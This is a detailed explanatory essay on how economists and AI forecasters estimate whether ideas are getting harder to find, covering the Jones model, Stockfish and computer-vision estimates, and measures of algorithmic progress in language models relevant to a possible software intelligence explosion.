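Growiec and colleagues think the usual equation is wrong because it includes researchers as the only input. They add capital, such as laboratories and computers, and find that researchers and capital are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. Extra researchers therefore achieve less and less unless capital grows with them. After allowing for this, they find that research productivity fluctuated around a constant level, and conclude that there was a shortage of capital rather than ideas.

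Bloom and colleagues divide all research spending by the wage, including what companies spend on machines, so their measure counts equipment but doesn't treat it as a separate input. Treating it separately would not by itself remove the decline in research productivity. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research capital grew by 3.4% a year and the number of researchers by 2.1%, so an input that combines them grows faster than a head count. Dividing the same percentage growth by a faster-growing input makes research productivity fall more steeply. Growiec and colleagues' different conclusion seems to come more from using new patents as output than from including capital, although they report largely similar results with an adjusted measure of total factor productivity.

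Others blame the organisations that do the research. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, suggests that companies such as Intel may have got worse at research, and the economists Klüppel and Knott also think the problem lies within firms. Bloom and colleagues' data on listed companies cannot rule this out. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, so the problem was not confined to a few badly run ones, but a general decline in management would produce the same pattern.

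An essay in the magazine Asterisk attributes the decline to markets. A better product, such as an improved seed, raises national productivity only if its maker wins customers from weaker competitors. The essay cites research finding that the average American firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. It also reports, citing Fort and colleagues, that breakthrough patents per research dollar have risen while the stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen.

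If this is right, the β of 3.1 overstates how hard ideas are to find, because it includes a growing failure to use them. An economic forecaster may still want to include that failure, since new technology has to pass through the same markets. Someone forecasting AI software has less reason to, because a developer can adopt a more efficient training method as soon as it works, without waiting for market shares to change.

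### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the economy-wide estimate to technology in general. They set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, which gives an *r* of 0.31, almost the same as Bloom and colleagues' value. Yet they expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

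An *r* far below 1 doesn't rule this out, because technology as a whole doesn't have to generate the extra research that speeds it up. Most of that research would come from companies adding computing power and improving their AI models. The resulting AI researchers would then work on medicine, energy and everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

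The exponents determine how much research this takes. Running history ten times as fast requires 10^(1/λ) times the research input there would have been at the same stage of technology, or about 22 times as much with λ = 0.75. The input must also grow ten times as fast from there. At 4.3% a year, the American average since the 1930s, it would have risen about 74-fold over the century, and that rise must now happen within the decade. By the end, research input must therefore be about 1,600 times its level at the start. With Bloom and colleagues' λ of 1, the first factor would be 10 and the total about 740, although *r* is nearly the same.

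The calculation treats AI's thinking as equivalent to everything that research budgets pay for. But the research input that Bloom and colleagues measure includes laboratories and materials, which would not increase a thousandfold just because thinking did. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in mathematics and computer science, and less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics.

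### The economy as a guide to software

The economy-wide value of *r* is a poor first guess for software. Research effort grew at broadly similar rates in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, by 4.3% a year for the economy and 6.8% for chips. For crops, it rose between sixfold and 24-fold in forty years, according to the summary in Asterisk, or about 4.5% to 8% a year. Output growth varied far more, from about 1.5% a year for the economy and crop yields to 35% for transistors. Most of the variation in *r* therefore comes from how fast the chosen measure of output grew.

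MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level falls by a factor of about three each year. In balanced growth with an *r* of 0.32, that would require research input to grow about 31-fold every year, which no field has managed for long. With an *r* of 5, it would require growth of only 25% a year. AI software may be far from balanced growth, as young fields often are, so these figures don't establish its true *r*, but they do make a value as low as the economy's 0.32 hard to believe.

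Chips are a closer match, because engineers measure the technology directly and it improves by many doublings. But they may be an unusually favorable case. Bloom and colleagues examined many more cases than they published, and dropped those for which they couldn't match the research to the output. They dropped the price of light, for example, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to its fall. Fields with a single long-running measure of progress are easier to study, and progress in them may also have been unusually steady. An *r* of 5 for chips also does not carry over to software unchanged, even if the two kinds of research get harder at the same rate, because doubling the transistors per chip does not double the research that chips can do.

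## Estimates from chess engines, solvers and computer vision

Software is easier to study than an economy because researchers can run a saved old version of a program against the new one. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for the chess engine Stockfish and four other areas of computing, and re-estimated it for the US economy for comparison. Most later AI forecasts draw on their estimates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes their work as the most detailed study so far of the returns to software research.

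Much of the survey is about statistical method, which can change the estimates greatly. For Stockfish, dividing one growth rate by another gives an *r* of 2.4, above the threshold of 1, while a full fit to the same data gives 0.82, below it.

### Four methods

The growth-ratio method is exact in balanced growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works outside balanced growth if research input I keeps rising and λ is large. Each year adds to progress in proportion to I^λ, so when λ is large, the latest year contributes more than all earlier years combined, and the field's starting level no longer matters.

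Log-linear regression also uses the ups and downs within the record. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation gives

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I + error

An analyst divides the record into short periods, calculates the growth rate, the level of the technology and the research input in each, and fits the equation by ordinary least squares. The fit gives a positive β if growth slows as *A* rises, and a positive λ if growth speeds up when research input rises. The equation has three unknown constants, so the analyst needs growth rates for at least three periods, or four if the data are noisy. The method fails if the technology doesn't improve or gets worse in any period, because the growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. Using longer periods averages out the setbacks, but it also averages out changes in research input.

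Maximum likelihood estimation assumes that in each interval A^β rises by an amount proportional to I^λ, plus a random amount. A computer searches for the values of β, λ and the typical size of the random amount that make the observed record most probable. The random amount can include rare, large jumps, which matter in software because one new idea may be worth years of ordinary work. If the random amount followed a bell curve, such a jump would be practically impossible, and the fit would distort the exponents to account for it.

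The drawback is that the model requires an assumption about how luck affects research. In one version, each unit of research effort has its own luck, and in another, everyone working at the same moment shares it. The two equations differ in a single term, but Erdil and colleagues report that the choice changes the estimates substantially. They chose a version in which randomness builds up in step with expected progress.

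Analysts can use Bayesian updating when there is too little data for these other methods. Before looking at the data, they write down how plausible each value of the exponents seems (the prior), then reweight those values by how well each predicts the data. This method gives an answer even with a single data point, but much of that answer then comes from the prior.

Erdil and colleagues recommend never using the method that Bloom and colleagues chose for the US economy, although they estimate that its error in that case was only a few percent.

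### The US economy

In Bloom and colleagues' data, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input grew by 5.15%, a growth ratio of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues could not use regression because productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so they used maximum likelihood, with normally distributed noise and no jumps, and got an *r* of 0.245. The two methods give similar values here, and both values are close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues published.

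The separate exponents are much less certain. The best fit has a β of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.5, and a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.8. The trouble is collinearity. Productivity and research input both rose fairly steadily for decades, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two series, and a statistician can tell their effects apart only from the years in which they moved differently. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ shrinks the effective number of observations by a factor of 1 − ρ²:

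67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

So 67 yearly observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

If both series had grown at exactly steady rates, a λ of 1 with a β of about 3.7 would fit no better than setting both exponents to zero. That would mean that hiring researchers has no effect, productivity grows by itself, and ideas aren't getting harder to find.

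Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13). They also bootstrapped the fit, repeating it 100 times on artificially varied data. Six of the runs gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. These runs raise the standard error of *r* to 17.4, and in theory it is infinite. Leaving them out gives a median *r* of 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks a growing research workforce drove American productivity must have other reasons for thinking so. They think this strengthens the complaint by Guzey and colleagues that the choice of research series was arbitrary. But a test with so little effective data would probably miss a real effect, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists. Someone who already believes that λ is well above zero can still use these data to estimate *r* at about 0.25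 to 0.3 with some confidence.

### Stockfish

Stockfish's developers work in the open and estimate how many Elo points each added improvement gained. Erdil and colleagues used the exponential formula given earlier to convert these gains into savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. This gave them daily figures for input and 255 measurements of efficiency over roughly a decade.

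Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The model for Stockfish therefore allows rare upward jumps, unlike the one for the US economy. The best fit was:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| *r* | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The exponents are estimated far more precisely than those for the US economy because testing and efficiency did not rise closely together. This time, a λ of zero fits the data poorly (p = 0.004).

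The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80% of the readings and used it to predict the rest. The later readings were about 16 times as probable under the version in which testing affects progress as under the version in which it doesn't, a modest advantage for a fifth of the record. They chose the 80% cut so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier cut, neither version would have given large jumps much probability, and the comparison would have depended on which one predicted the 2020 jump less badly. They consider the evidence weaker than they would like, partly because developers may test more when progress looks promising.

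The estimate of *r* is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so a value above it is quite possible. Epoch AI calls the result "weak evidence" against runaway self-improvement. The standard error covers only chance variation within one model, not the choice of noise or the conversion from Elo, and an error in the conversion alone could put *r* above 1.

### Why the growth ratio is three times too high

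Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives the growth ratio of 2.4. With the fitted exponents, however, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency (0.825 × 23%), so the 55% growth rate had to be falling. The equation for a changing growth rate implies that it was falling by about 17% a year, since 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 is about −0.17.

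In a young project, many easy improvements are still waiting to be made. Progress is fast at first even if nobody adds any research effort, and the growth-ratio method wrongly credits this early progress to the increase in effort. Maximum likelihood can correct for it because the readings show growth slowing while testing increased. (If something else slowed the measured gains, the fit would mistake that for diminishing returns and put *r* too low.)

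The size of the error follows from the solution of the Jones equation. If research input grows at a steady rate,

growth ratio / true r = log(1 + s(M − 1)) / log M

Here *s* is the technology's growth rate at the start of the record, divided by its balanced-growth rate, and *M* is the factor by which I^λ has risen since. If *s* is 1, the growth ratio is exact. Otherwise the error fades only as *M* becomes large, which depends on the total growth in research input, not the number of years.

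Stockfish's testing grew about tenfold in a decade, at 23% a year treated as a continuous rate. But with a λ of 0.392, *M* is only about 2.5. For the growth ratio to be 2.9 times too high, efficiency must have initially grown nearly nine times as fast as in balanced growth. On a smooth path with these numbers, efficiency would rise 3.5-fold in the first year and by only 36% in the tenth. For the US economy, research input rose about 30-fold and the fitted λ is 1.33, so *M* is around 90 and the starting point hardly matters, which is why the methods agree there.

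Forecasters still use the growth ratio for AI. Cunningham and colleagues use it to calculate the returns to research, explicitly assuming balanced growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to the computing power needed to run a finished model. Both rely on hiring data from frontier AI companies. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. That is a 13-fold increase over three years, not much more than the increase in Stockfish's testing over a decade. If λ is as low in AI research as in chess programming, these growth ratios could be about as far off as Stockfish's. They could also err in the other direction if progress at the companies began below its balanced rate.

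### Four fields with one growth rate each

Most software has no record like Stockfish's. For four more fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, taken from earlier studies. The fields were computer vision (recognizing images), reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (which work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule). They measured research input by counting the people who had published on each subject according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

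The table gives the Bayesian results. The doubling times for authors follow from the published growth ratios.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Growth ratio | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
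| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers have the highest *r*, although computer vision improved more than twice as fast, because the number of people writing about SAT solvers grew slowly while the number of computer vision authors grew more than 500-fold in ten years. Part of that increase comes from how Erdil and colleagues defined the field. They counted only people whose papers OpenAlex had labelled as both computer vision and deep learning, and deep learning was a small field in 2012. As they point out, a narrow count of a young field grows much faster than a broad one. If the number of relevant researchers had instead doubled every two years, the growth ratio for computer vision would be 2.7.

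The value for SAT solvers has little evidence behind it. Erdil and colleagues based the doubling time on the abstract of a 2020 paper, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider wrote that better algorithms had "at least as much impact" as better hardware. Hardware efficiency doubles about every two years under Moore's law, so Erdil and colleagues assumed the same for the solvers. Progress has been much faster than this on some SAT problems and much slower on others. "At least" also suggests that two years may be too long, in which case *r* would be higher still.

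All four medians are above 1, but only the SAT solver estimate has a 90% interval entirely above 1. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* are therefore not quite right to say that none of the four is significantly above 1. Epoch AI trusts the Stockfish estimate most because its data are best, though it still considers returns above 1 very plausible for software. The Google DeepMind paper concludes that developers should prepare for accelerating progress even though the evidence is inconclusive.

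### What the prior contributes

A single growth rate cannot determine β, λ, θ and the amount of noise, so the estimates also depend on the prior. Erdil and colleagues wanted a vague prior, so they gave β and λ each a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts half the probability below 1 and 90% of it between about 0.08 and 12.7. Dividing one by the other gives a prior for *r* with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. The upper end of that interval is about 1,400 times the lower end, whereas the interval for computer vision after the update spans only a factor of three.

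That is a lot to learn from one number, and much of it comes from a further assumption about how fast each technology was growing at the start. They scaled this part of the prior so that balanced growth would be the typical outcome. In the formula above, this means assuming that *s* is probably close to 1, in which case the growth ratio is roughly right. Each of the four medians lies between 1 (the middle of the prior) and that field's growth ratio.

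Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption matters. If a technology progresses much more slowly than the assumed starting rate, the calculation tends to count some of the shortfall as diminishing returns, which lowers *r*. A prior that expected young fields to start well above balance would have produced lower values for all four.

Comparing the Stockfish result with the others is therefore misleading. Maximum likelihood put Stockfish's *r* at about a third of its growth ratio because the readings showed progress slowing. An average growth rate can't show a slowdown, so the Bayesian method could not have detected one in computer vision even if it had occurred. By growth ratio alone, Stockfish's 2.4 is higher than the values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming. At least some of the apparent difference between chess, with an *r* below 1, and these fields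 therefore comes from the estimation method.

If computer vision had started as far above balance as Stockfish and had the same λ, the formula implies that its growth ratio would be about 1.8 times too high and its true *r* would be around 0.8. The error would be smaller than for Stockfish because the number of authors grew so much. No one has shown that computer vision did start that far above balance, but the published interval also extends down to about 0.8, so it doesn't rule out an *r* below 1.

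The separate exponents from these four fields are even less useful. The median λ ranges from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, though they hope the ratio of the exponents is still reasonably accurate.

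### Running time, training and samples

The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. For Stockfish, SAT solvers and linear programming, *A* is the inverse of the running time needed for a given result. For computer vision, it is the inverse of the computation needed for training. For reinforcement learning, it is the inverse of the number of samples of experience a system needs to reach a given score.

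The threshold of 1 applies most directly to running time, and Epoch AI warns that the other two efficiency measures don't match the model exactly. The running-time data come from chess engines and solvers, which don't do AI research, while the data for the two AI fields use the other two measures.

A system that needs half as many samples does not necessarily need half as much computation, because its developers may have reduced the number of samples by using more computation on each one. Training efficiency is closer to what forecasters want, but converting it into a number of working copies requires another assumption, such as the factor of two that Davidson and Houlden use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for training and running a model, and calls for a measure that combines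 the two.

### Newer estimates

In 2025 Ho and Whitfill repeated the Bayesian analysis for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers as research input. The central estimate of *r* was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, where the whole 90% interval was above 1. The intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking means little. Like the original, this analysis had only an average growth rate for each field and used a prior that favours balanced growth. It extends the earlier result to the kind of AI that forecasters care about most, but does not fix the problem found with Stockfish.

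The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Like the computer vision data, these records measure training efficiency, but they also show progress step by step.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much labour the records took. In interviews, two leading contestants estimated that six of their records took about 142 hours in total. Those records made training 9.8% faster overall, or about 1% for every 14 hours. For the other records, METR used a language model to estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it, then multiplied the results by 1.58 because the model's estimates for the six known records were too low. From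 January 2025, each 1% speedup took about 16 hours, with no clear upward trend.

During that time the record fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half, so efficiency doubled while the labour needed for each further 1% improvement stayed the same. In the Jones equation with λ = 1, this gives a β of about zero, which would mean that ideas had not become harder to find and that *r* was enormous. METR's researchers were surprised by this and doubt that it would hold over a wider range.

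A single doubling is a weak test in any case, because with Stockfish's β of 0.476 the labour needed for each 1% improvement would have risen by only 39%, for example from 14 hours to about 19. The estimates of hours are too uncertain to rule out a rise of that size. The language model's estimates agreed only weakly with what contestants remembered. For one record, the model's estimate was about seven hours, while the contestant reported 40. The contestants also told METR that there were fewer ideas left to try, but that their tools and intuition had improved. Better tools could therefore have hidden a real decline in what an hour of unaided work would achieve.

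Starting the count earlier gives nearly the opposite answer, that ideas got harder to find very quickly. Each 1% improvement cost about $200 of contestants' labour before January 2025 and about $2,500 afterwards. This 12-fold rise probably overstates the change, because contestants' hours leave out the outside research behind most of the speedup. They leave out more of it in the early part of the record, when borrowing was easiest and contestants mostly applied techniques that other people had already developed. In an earlier analysis of 77 records, METR (2026) found that imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas three times faster, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6 times faster.

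## Measuring how fast AI software improves

Every growth-ratio estimate of *r* for AI starts from an estimate of how fast the software improves. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this rate almost exactly, but only for a single small model. For AI in general, analysts have to infer it from systems that many organisations trained with very different amounts of computing power. Anson Ho (2026) collected the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. Including their margins of error, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

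A growth ratio uses exponential growth rates, so *r* is inversely proportional to the doubling time. Raising the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold halves the doubling time, so it doubles *r* rather than tripling it. Even so, going from one end of Ho's range to the other would change *r* about 60-fold.

### One target or many systems

The older method fixes a level of performance and tracks the least computation needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the level of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. A system reached that level if its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They re-implemented popular open-source systems and counted the arithmetic operations each needed in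 training to reach it. The minimum number of operations fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled roughly every 16 months.

The other method fits a single equation to many systems. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) did this for image recognition on ImageNet. Its dataset covered about a hundred systems, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. The equation relates performance to computing power, data and algorithms, and any improvement over time that computing power and data can't explain counts as algorithmic progress. By this measure, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months.

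Measuring against a fixed target misses some progress. A new technique counts only if someone uses it to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, and Hernandez and Brown point out that most researchers reported better results rather than reductions in compute. Techniques that help only at higher accuracy are never counted. A fitted equation captures gains at every level of accuracy, but its estimate of software progress also includes anything else that improved over time and isn't in the equation. The two results are compatible, since the 95% interval around the nine-month estimate runs from four to 25 months.

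The choice between the nine-month and 16-month figures nevertheless changes *r* by a factor of 16/9, or about 1.8. The growth ratio of 1.45 for computer vision uses the nine-month figure. With 16 months it would be 0.82, below the threshold of 1. The two ends of the nine-month figure's interval would give 3.3 and 0.52.

The rate may also depend on which benchmark an analyst picks, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one, as Ho wrote in an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024).

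### Language models

For language models, the usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next token (a word or part of one). They fitted about 90 versions of an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and chose one of this form:

loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

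*N* is the effective size of the model and *D* is the effective amount of training text. Each is the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, so in the equation a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015. The number of operations in training is roughly proportional to model size times training text, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. It doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is 2.7-fold growth per year, which forecasters usually round to three.

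This rate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues also assumed a constant rate, so their result can't show a slowdown.

They also assumed that every organisation has equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false, as Anson Ho now acknowledges. If organisations with more computing power also have better or worse software, the fit attributes some of the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that the error could go in either direction and that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the published one. An *r* calculated from that lower rate would also be a ninth as large.

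*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead estimates progress from the performance of finished AI systems. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, it depends on computing power and algorithms, and algorithms improve through computing power spent on experiments. Given how steadily computing power grew, the trend implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

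Unlike pretraining loss, the time horizon also reflects post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. But the estimate of 3.5 depends on the assumption that researchers' thinking is not an input. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable, and it rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone, regardless of the data.

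Anson Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He reached it by judgment rather than by calculation from a dataset, weighing the published estimates, which mostly leave out post-training, against a few direct comparisons. In one of these, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 did far better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, released in 2020, although the two took about the same computing power to train. That comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year, so the tenfold figure includes a large allowance for what such comparisons miss. He warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

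The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to individual innovations. They tested the best-known innovations of the period on small models and used estimates from the literature for others. For small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

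The table converts these rates into doubling times. The last column shows the growth ratio each rate would imply if a doubling time of 8.4 months implied a ratio of exactly 1 and the measure of research input stayed the same.

| Source and scope | Gain per year | Doubling time | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | at most 1.5-fold | 20 months or more | at most 0.42 |
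| Gundlach and colleagues, total to be explained at the frontier | 2.5-fold | 9.2 months | 0.92 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, finished systems | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.27 |
| Anson Ho, all of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months | 2.3 (0.7 to 4) |

Replacing the 2024 rate with Ho's guess more than doubles *r*, even though the data on research effort are unchanged. The higher figure may well be closer to the truth, because post-training has contributed so much since 2023, but it has the least data behind it.

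### Better algorithms or better data

If AI software became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different. He thinks much of the measured progress came from better training data, and some from growth in computing power.

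*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter their text heavily and generate much of it with other AI models to target the skills they want a model to have. Millidge guesses that Llama 2, an older model, still beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so the newer model counts as more efficient overall, even though part of its advantage comes from learning less of what the tests leave out.

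Some of the savings also leave out computation that somebody else has already done. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% as much computing power to train. If we count only its own training run, DistilBERT is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But nobody could have made it without first training BERT, so a company that wants to advance the frontier doesn't get the same saving.

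Ho doubts that data explain all of the improvement, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Estimates of *r* count better data as software progress in the numerator, so the denominator should include the effort that produced the data. Millidge notes that the two largest data-labelling firms each have revenue of around $1 billion, which as far as he can tell comes mostly from AI companies. A count of AI researchers or published papers leaves this work out. If data work grew faster than the number of researchers, the estimate of *r* is too high.

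### Savings that depend on the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining progress to a few innovations whose savings grow with the size of the training run. In their first experiments, they took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation it took to reach a fixed loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

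They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer reached an easy target with 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and a harder one with 29 times less. By extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected how developers divided computing power between larger models and more text, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

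This can make growth in computing power look like software progress. Suppose someone invents a new method in 2017 and nobody invents anything afterwards.

1. On a training run of 10^19 operations, the method cuts the computation needed tenfold. The saving doubles whenever the run becomes ten times as large, so it is 20-fold at 10^20 operations and 160-fold at 10^23.
2. Companies enlarge their training runs by a factor of 4.1 every year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months.
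3. An analyst compares each year's largest model with what the old method would have needed. The saving doubles every 20 months, so the analyst reports that software is improving by 53% a year.
4. A second analyst compares the same models with the 2017 method and finds no progress at all.

Both analysts are right about their own comparison. But if the companies stopped enlarging their training runs, the software progress the first analyst measured would also stop, no matter how many researchers the companies employed. Someone using a growth ratio would have attributed all of that progress to the researchers.

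An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues puts an extreme version of the problem into a single formula:

C = min(A, T) · T

*C* stands for capabilities, *A* for the level of algorithms and *T* for the computing power used in training. As long as *A* is smaller than *T*, capabilities are the product of the two, as in the usual notion of effective compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capabilities equal *T*², and better algorithms add nothing until computing power catches up. If *A* stays at 100 while *T* goes from 10 to 20, *C* rises from 100 to 400. An analyst who assumes *C* = *A* × *T* attributes one of the two doublings in *C* to computing power and the other to algorithms, although the algorithms haven't changed.

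Under this formula, if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *A* would soon equal *T* and progress would end. This would happen even if *r*, measured while computing power was growing, had been well above 1.

The main reply is that the growth of computing power may have determined which ideas researchers looked for. If next year's training run will be four times as large, it is worth looking for techniques that help only on large runs, but not for ones that save a little computing power on small runs. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers would have looked for savings at that scale and might have found them. If so, the historical record is weak evidence of what they could have found, because it reflects what they chose to work on.

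Evidence from small models partly supports this reply. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the NanoGPT contestants made training 33 times faster in about two years without ever enlarging their target. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Both figures measure time instead of operations, so they include gains from running more operations per second on the same chip. That means they aren't directly comparable with the 100-fold limit that Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs between 2012 and 2023. But they make it hard to argue that small training runs have little room for improvement.

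Ho also questions the results of Gundlach and colleagues because their LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations and they extrapolated to about 10^23. Even at that scale, by his calculation, their findings imply an improvement of only 2.23-fold a year, far below his own figure of tenfold. Their reconstruction leaves out better data and post-training, which could account for part of the gap. Ho notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which better data can explain but scale dependence can't. He concludes that both matter, which fits the evidence, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

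### Training, running and new capabilities

The measures discussed so far cover the compute needed to train a model. Software can also improve by reducing the compute needed to run a model, or by giving AI abilities that no earlier model had, however much compute it used. Hernandez and Brown chose to measure training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the compute needed to run them. Running compute matters more directly for AI that does its own research.

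Analysts don't always separate progress in training models from progress in running them. An essay titled *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates together: Ho and colleagues' eight-month doubling time, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and threefold a year from another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress*. The doubling times are similar, at eight, six and seven and a half months, but they don't independently confirm a single rate, because the first concerns training, while *Price of Progress* starts from what customers pay to run a model and subtracts the fall in hardware prices. The two rates could easily diverge, for example if developers trained smaller models for longer, which makes them cheaper to run but not to train.

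In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues that new capabilities need to be treated separately. In the simple Jones model, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace any researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

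His model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better software helps in two ways. It increases the research output that AI delivers per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do (efficiency), and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do (capability). Each has its own return to research:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

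When the technology level rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η percent and the human-only share falls by μ percent. The parameter σ measures how well more output on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. With computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the smaller of the two returns exceeds 1.

Neither kind of improvement can replace the other. If AI became vastly cheaper to run but learned no new tasks, the tasks that only humans can do would still limit total research. With σ at 0.61, halving the share of those tasks raises the limit almost sixfold, because the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks. But reaching the higher limit takes more AI labour, and if AI became no cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover the new tasks as well as the old ones, leaving less for each.

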